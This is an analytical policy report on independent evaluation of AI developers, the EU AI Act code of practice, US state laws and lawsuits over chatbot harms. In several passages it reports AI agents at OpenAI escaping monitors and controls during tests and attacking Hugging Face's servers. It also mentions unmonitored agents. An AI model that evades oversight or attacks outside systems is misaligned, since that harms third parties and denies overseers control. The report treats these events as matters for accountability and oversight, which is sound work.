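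METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of that evidence because they can't examine it themselves.

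### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that inside access produces useful results. Early experience suggests that this is a problem. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days at OpenAI, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. Even with much better access at Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

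However, access makes some stronger tests possible. Suppose 1% of agents' work sessions at a company escape its monitor. If evaluators choose 300 sessions at random, there is only about a 5% chance that they will miss the problem. If the company chooses the 300 sessions, they learn almost nothing about the rest from a clean result. Evaluators on site can also compare what the company tells them with what they observe, and ask for more when the two don't match. At OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood Research asked how the company had compiled its data and requested a more complete set of transcripts.

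*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly findings about a particular system, based heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Findings about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
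| 3 | Findings that take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Findings that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Transluce's pilot seems closer to level 1, because it examines selected tests on a few models. METR has the kind of access at Anthropic that level 2 requires, but a level 2 audit would also have to cover the whole company. Neither arrangement could rule out that a company was hiding something important.

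*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that each conclusion state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stop being true. This rule would suit METR's agreement that misalignment risk was low, which could lapse when a new model's capabilities invalidate its assumptions.

### Whether evaluators can stay independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

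METR's published work is some evidence against capture. It twice found Anthropic's evidence inadequate while agreeing with the conclusion, and it told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence in November. An evaluator that wanted to please its host could easily have left out both facts. But METR also admitted that it left out some unflattering claims, which supports part of Gyges's argument, and readers can't judge how much those omissions mattered.

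Evaluators can also become dependent on the developers that pay them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to embed evaluators and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions allow an ordinary fee but not one that depends on the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

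These measures would reduce conflicts of interest, but a developer could still end a voluntary arrangement. An evaluator that expects to return next year therefore has a reason to be careful about what it publishes now, even if nobody at the company mentions that possibility.

### Whose questions get asked

Embedded evaluation also favours certain kinds of expertise. METR works inside both companies, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. None of OpenAI's four assessments is designed to study how ChatGPT affects its users' lives.

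An evaluator who sees what the developer sees can also miss what the developer misses. Having six more people read the company's records won't uncover a case those records don't contain, such as that of the pensioner with the forged bank letter. Complaints from members of the public may get even less attention if a company can point to respected experts working in its own building.

The simplest remedy is to embed more kinds of organisation. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which knows what an attack by AI agents looks like to the victim because OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The AI Evaluator Forum also insists that embedding should add to other forms of oversight, including broader access for independent researchers, and Transluce agrees. However, bringing in more people with different backgrounds takes staff time and gives more people access to commercial secrets.

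### Secrets and the three dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators may learn secrets that nobody meant to show them, for example by overhearing a conversation about a new training method or seeing a screen unrelated to their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends methods from other industries. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable office with read-only access to the systems of the bank they are inspecting. In American patent cases, experts read a rival's source code on secured computers. They can't take copies away, and every inspection is logged. Evaluators could also agree to wait before joining a competitor. The developer's own employees may be free to join one immediately, so a well-supervised evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than they do.

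Legal exposure is harder to control. After a data breach at Capital One, an American bank, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. An evaluator's notes on an AI company could become evidence in the same way, so developers that invite evaluators would face a risk that more secretive rivals avoid. Evaluators can promise to warn the company about a court's demand and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential, but GovAI's researchers accept that developers will largely have to tolerate this risk. If evaluations could never produce unwelcome evidence, they would give the public little assurance.

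In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared information with METR, in a dispute that showed how confidentiality can conflict with outside scrutiny. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information.

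The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in and answered the allegations in a public letter. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

These accounts may be compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule to report a real safety problem. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether METR was already entitled to see it, and whether the researchers could have raised their concerns through an approved channel.

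Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators. Von Arx told NPR that evaluators need to interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots", though a company has good reasons to control who shares customers' data or details of its security. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions call for candid conversations with staff and protect evaluators from retaliation, but they don't mention protecting the employees who talk to evaluators. At OpenAI, an engineer who isn't on Apollo's approved list would have to tell the company before discussing the 60 unmonitored agents with Apollo.

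## What does the law ask of developers, outsiders and regulators?

Developers can withdraw from voluntary evaluations but must comply with the law. The EU and California already have laws on the most capable models, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws make developers responsible for the first search for risks. They differ in what developers must tell the authorities and in whether anyone can challenge a developer's view of which risks matter.

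### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, *Article 55*, includes the Act's definition of a systemic risk, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

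The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that could shape what is expected of developers worldwide. Signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. According to the Act's text, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, developers that don't follow the code must show the Commission that they have another adequate way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

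Measure 2.1 of the code gives signatories two ways to identify systemic risks. They compile their own list, and they must also include four named risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks that a model enables.
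- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer starts its own list from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples that include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. Most companies' safety frameworks leave these risks out. The developer then decides which risks meet the legal definition of a systemic risk and can drop the others.

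The scam letters show how much discretion this leaves developers. A developer could leave fraud off the list by arguing that it isn't specific to the most advanced models, because older ones also write convincing letters. Or it could treat a scam aimed at millions of people as harmful manipulation, which the code defines to include deception and personalised targeting, and would then have to assess it.

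### Which outside information counts

The code refers to many outside sources, but it makes only some of them compulsory.

| Outside source | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office, its Scientific Panel and bodies the office endorses | Take into account relevant information they communicate |
| Independent evaluators before release | Have them test the model, with two exceptions |
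| Independent evaluators after release | Give an adequate number of them free access, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one |
| Users and downstream companies that know of a serious incident | Tell them about any direct reporting channels |
| Police reports, the press, social media, research papers and incident databases | Review sources such as these for serious incidents |
| Expert panels, surveys of the public and community consultations | Nothing specific: Measure 3.1 gives them as examples |
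| User feedback, bug bounties and dialogue with affected stakeholders | Consider them: Measure 3.5 gives them as examples |

Measure 3.1 requires developers to gather information that isn't tied to a particular model, and Measure 3.5 requires them to monitor a model after release. Neither requires them to speak to anyone a model has harmed. A developer could rely on web searches, literature reviews and market analysis for the information, and on records of broken usage rules for the monitoring. The code's introductory text recognises the importance of engaging lay representatives of civil society, but the code creates no separate commitment to do so. Kallina and colleagues found that companies already tend to consult the people who matter to their revenue, and the code gives them little reason to consult anyone else.

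Evaluators have a much stronger position. After release, the developer must give the evaluators it selects free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't retaliate legally or technically against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

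The developer can skip outside testing before release if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the code, a developer that identifies a systemic risk must estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined contained such scores. The developer must put its estimates in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives without redactions by the time the model goes on sale. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

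Measure 4.1 then leaves it to the developer to define which risks are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the developer must set measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including one tier the model has not reached. It must allow a safety margin, explain why its criteria are adequate, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria.

Suppose two developers test whether a chatbot can guide a beginner through the five stages of making a known toxin. One sets its top tier at three stages and the other at five. A model that can guide a beginner through four stages would need extra safeguards at the first company but perhaps not at the second. Both companies could comply with the code if they justified their tiers. The AI Office would have both unredacted frameworks, though, and could ask why the second company set its top tier so much higher.

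### Responsibility inside the company

Commitment 8 deals with a problem OpenAI had in July 2026, when the leaders handling a failure didn't know what other staff had learned about the agents. It requires a signatory to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that follows the arrangement below is presumed to have divided the roles properly.

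| Role | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk assessments and checking them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or products |
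| Assurance | Telling the board whether the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The people responsible for managing the risks also build the models, so they can change a design or delay a launch. They also have the most to lose from a delay, so the code assigns someone else to check them. Nobody in this arrangement has to represent users or affected people. A board committee could supervise an excellent process for the risks on the company's list without learning of a risk that the list omits.

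### Incident deadlines

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

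The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days after that.

The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that doesn't look can go a long time without missing it. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the rule applied, a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. Anthropic didn't find an incident from January 2026 until August. To prevent such delays, the code requires signatories to track relevant information before anything serious happens, since the evidence may otherwise be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Near misses have no deadline of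 their own, but developers must consider them when they look for risks.

### From a complaint to the AI Office

An invented case shows how a user's complaint could become a regulator's concern. On 1 March, a woman in Lyon writes to the support desk of a company that develops both an AI model and a chatbot. Her brother talked to the chatbot for weeks about a conspiracy, stopped taking his medication on its advice, and is now in hospital.

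If the support desk treats this as a complaint about a wrong answer, it may not escalate the case. Suppose instead that an investigator reads the conversation on 5 March and concludes that the chatbot probably contributed. The company then has 15 days to report serious harm to health, so it should notify the AI Office by 20 March. If the case remains unresolved, an update is due by 17 April.

The investigator also searches the logs and finds 300 similar conversations. Public mental health is one of the code's examples, so the company must consider whether this is a systemic risk. If the company decides that it is, it must estimate the risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable and update its Model Report. It must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. If the company decides that the risk isn't systemic, perhaps because older chatbots caused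 the same harm, its Model Report must still describe how it identified risks. The AI Office can question that reasoning, but the woman in Lyon will probably never see it.

If the company ignores her, she can go to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints about AI systems that only the office supervises. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, these are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and anyone with grounds for complaint can use the tool. She could allege that the chatbot manipulates vulnerable people in a way the Act prohibits. However, she can't use the tool to allege that the company failed to assess or report a systemic risk, because the tool doesn't cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55.

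A downstream company can make that complaint through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open to businesses that build products on another company's model. If the brother had used a wellness app built on the model, the app's maker could have accused the model's developer of neglecting systemic risk, but his sister still could not have. The AI Office might notice a pattern in complaints like hers and ask the developer about it, but no rule guarantees that.

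The Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert if a simple majority agrees. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model and request measures. The woman would first have to interest the panel's members in her brother's case.

### What the EU can now enforce

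Only the AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and it has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access an employee has. This access can go further than what OpenAI has offered its embedded evaluators. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what it is testing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is evidence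 of a breach and a risk of serious damage. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. In judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This guards against conflicts of interest, but organisations such as METR and Apollo have recent agreements with the companies they know best, so the Commission may have to choose between more experienced experts and more independent ones.

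The AI Office can demand the records behind a risk assessment, but it is too small to repeat every test. Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, reported before enforcement began that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

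### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about their escaped agents, and that the office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

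Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the agents attacked any EU-based organisations.

The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during research. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore doesn't cover the tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

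Each side has a reasonable argument. The exemption exists so that developers can find dangers before they sell a model, and a developer that feared a fine for every bad result might test less. But the Act doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real, although OpenAI hadn't intended to test anything there. The code also expects signatories to assess systemic risks throughout development, which helps show what a careful developer should do, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's reach. If the exemption covers these incidents, the EU's strongest powers would apply only after some of the most dangerous work is over.

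### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use outside evaluators for every model.

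The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The case in Lyon would fall far short of this definition. So would most fraud, because the losses come from thousands of separate crimes. California has a separate law, SB 243, on companion chatbots.

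New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 more closely. Unlike SB 53, the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and it gives them less time to report incidents.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies risks | The developer, which must include four named risks | The developer, within the law's definition | The developer, within a similar definition |
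| Who sets the acceptable level | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | The new state office |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

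The three laws define incidents differently, so New York's short deadline doesn't make its law stricter in every respect. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code. In California, it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, California's law generally requires someone to be hurt or a catastrophic risk to come about.

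California's law does better than the EU's on two points. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident directly to the Office of Emergency Services, whereas the EU's complaint tool does not cover the equivalent duties. Large developers must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California's law thus covers internal use explicitly, while lawyers in Europe disagree about whether the Act does.

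### Staff who report a risk

Employees can tell a regulator what a company leaves out of its reports. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a developer report breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. These people include contractors and shareholders as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection against retaliation applied only from August 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*).

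SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. A support worker who notices a dangerous pattern in complaints might have to rely on California's general employment law. The RAISE Act has no protection for employees, but New York's general labour law covers workers who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

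None of these rules clearly protects an employee who talks to an embedded evaluator. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had allegedly shared information with METR, which is neither a public authority nor one of the recipients listed in SB 53. They might have had more protection if they had sent the same information to the attorney general, who would probably have understood it less well than METR. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients.

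### Independent verification organisations

Some American proposals would move part of the judgment about risk from developers to independent verification organisations (IVOs). These private bodies, licensed by the government, would check whether developers keep their risks within set limits. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a version that would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. It did not become law that year.

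In a typical design, the government decides which outcomes matter and how safe developers must be. Each IVO chooses its own tests and can update them without new legislation. It retests a model when something changes and can withdraw its approval. This arrangement would address the complaint that officials know too little about AI to write detailed rules. It would also separate the party that sets the acceptable level of risk from the party that profits from the model.

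The main danger is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. Suppose three IVOs are competing for five large developers. An IVO that refuses to approve a model could lose that developer, a fifth of the market, to a more lenient rival. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities for the banks that paid them. A government could limit the damage by assigning verifiers at random or revoking the licences of those that miss serious problems. But it would then need enough expertise to recognise a bad verifier, and the lack of such expertise was a main reason for having IVOs.

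Two bills in Congress would give the federal government a direct role. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing programme at the Department of Energy that developers would have to join before releasing advanced AI systems. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed federal protection for AI employees who report dangers. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. The Trump administration has opposed separate AI laws in each state, so the future of SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends partly on the federal government.

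### How much of the ranking stays with the developer

California leaves the most to the developer. The law limits what counts as catastrophic risk, but the company chooses its own thresholds, decides what risk is acceptable and promises to follow its own framework. Ambitious promises create far more legal risk than vague ones, so the law gives careful companies a reason to write less. New York follows the same approach, but its new office may press for more detail. The EU goes further by naming four risks and requiring reasons that a regulator can test, but even there no official ranks manipulation against cyberattacks or says how likely a disaster is.

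There are good reasons for this restraint. The developer has the test results and sees new capabilities first. A legislature that ranked the risks in early 2025 might have given little weight to agents escaping from tests. Regulators with a few dozen specialists could easily demand the wrong safeguard. A company that follows an official list also has less reason to look beyond it, whereas one that has to write down its own reasons can't blame the regulator's list when it misses a risk.

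The argument against letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable is that the choice isn't a technical finding, so knowing more about the models doesn't entitle them to make it. A company that accepts a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster accepts it on behalf of people who may get nothing from its models. Campos and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limit, as the US aviation authority does for aircraft. But engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail, while nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to prove that it is below a given number.

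The EU's powers allow the AI Office to compare how developers treat the same risk, reject the weakest justifications and gradually establish a minimum standard. This would correct a developer that tolerates far more risk than its competitors, but it wouldn't help if every developer overlooked the same harm. The office would then need evidence from outside the industry, and the woman in Lyon can't use its complaint tool to argue that the company left her brother's illness off its list.

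## Who is answerable when a risk was known, missed or ignored?

Fining a developer doesn't compensate the people its model harmed, so they usually have to sue. Many of the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 depend on what the developer's own systems recorded before the harm, and on whether a developer that sees a danger has a duty to prevent it.

### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

The best-known economic argument for making developers pay comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to charge each loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

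The party that can most easily notice a harm from AI may not be the one that can most easily prevent it. The developer therefore may not be responsible for most such harm, even though it holds the logs and controls the model.

Suppose swindlers on a dating site use a model's letters to take $10 million a year from other users. Stopping most of them would cost the model's developer $6 million, because it would have to investigate many innocent businesses that also send near-identical messages. The site could stop most of them for $1 million by checking new accounts' payment details. If the site's 500,000 users each spent an hour a year checking up on strangers, it would cost them $10 million at $20 an hour. The site is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even if the developer sees the pattern first. But a warning from the developer would cost almost nothing, so the best rule might require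 the developer to report what it sees and the site to act on it.

In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a slightly different test, under which liability falls on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. A developer knows what a filter costs but may know little about what fraud costs the victims. Making the developer pay for some of those losses would give it a reason to find out.

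Both tests are about incentives, and they can assign a loss to someone who did nothing wrong. They mainly measure capability, which is only one part of responsibility as Saeri and colleagues define it. Someone who thinks wrongdoers should repair the harm they cause will also want to know what the developer knew and what it did about it.

### What moderation systems flagged in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message and image and recorded his decline as it happened.

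| Signal alleged in the complaint | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged per week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged per week by April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

The family also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age, and that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations for signs of a crisis. They say ChatGPT refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books, but OpenAI's systems never stopped his conversations about suicide. If that is accurate, OpenAI effectively ranked copyright infringement above suicide risk when it decided which requests to block.

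According to the allegations, the software gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%, although it showed preparations for his suicide. OpenAI could argue that its system did not detect the danger. The family could reply that, after months of warnings, the system should not have scored the image in isolation.

Even if the figures are right, they show only that software recorded a danger, not that any employee saw it. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so staff could not have read every flagged conversation. But the software could have responded without them, for example by ending a conversation after repeated flags. It would be odd if a company could build a system to detect suicidal users and then avoid responsibility because no person had read the results.

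OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 similar lawsuits coordinated in the same court, before Judge Ethan Schulman. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defectively designed product can be liable without having been careless, so a developer that never looked at its logs might still have to pay. If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families would have to prove negligence, and internal warnings would matter more. As of 1 December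 2026, it was still unresolved whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained what the company had known (O'Leary, 2026).

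| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system detects the account, and staff review it | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Investigators find a credible threat and recommend telling the police | The plaintiffs |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account but doesn't tell the police | Both |
| After the ban | The shooter uses a second account | Both |
| February 2026 | OpenAI finds the second account after her name becomes public, and gives it to the police | OpenAI |

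O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. Jones and Jones report in *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* that the first families to sue, in April, alleged that OpenAI did not call the police because doing so would have exposed how many violent conversations took place on ChatGPT and endangered a stock market listing worth nearly $1 trillion.

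Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI officials responsible for public relations, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any role. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

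OpenAI first argued that the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province then sued the company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In early December, a federal judge refused to seal all of the shooter's conversations, allowing only narrow redactions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court on 7 December to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. The company added that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

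OpenAI contrasts itself with a psychotherapist. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The contrast is partly persuasive, because a therapist is trained to assess patients and knows each one, while ChatGPT has more than a billion users. But OpenAI had assigned staff to decide whether to refer this account to the police, which makes it harder to argue that the company couldn't be expected to decide carefully. Whether that amounts to a legal duty is for the court to decide.

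A single call to the police would have taken little effort, but a policy of calling them more often might take much more. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Referring all of them would also send the police the names of 9,995 other people, including some who were writing crime fiction. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) therefore puts more weight on openness about how companies handle such cases than on a duty to report users.

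OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account now. She wrote that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the shooting. If they did, rechecking old bans against the new criteria might have identified the shooter in time. In March, the minister asked for such a check, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the previous year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

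### When the developer could have known

A company can also be at fault for failing to find out about a risk. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. By that standard, a developer can't defend itself by saying it never ran an obvious test.

The Raines make an argument of this kind, alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week and apparently tested the model's responses to self-harm with single questions, on which it scored 100%. When OpenAI later used multi-turn conversations, the score fell to 73.5%, though the two tests may not have been equally hard. People in distress often talk to a chatbot for hours, so testing longer conversations was an obvious step. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that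 its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations.

A developer can know that some users are at risk without knowing what any one user will do. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. That may be true of this user, but a developer with a billion users can expect a few to plan attacks, so it can reasonably be asked to prepare for such conversations.

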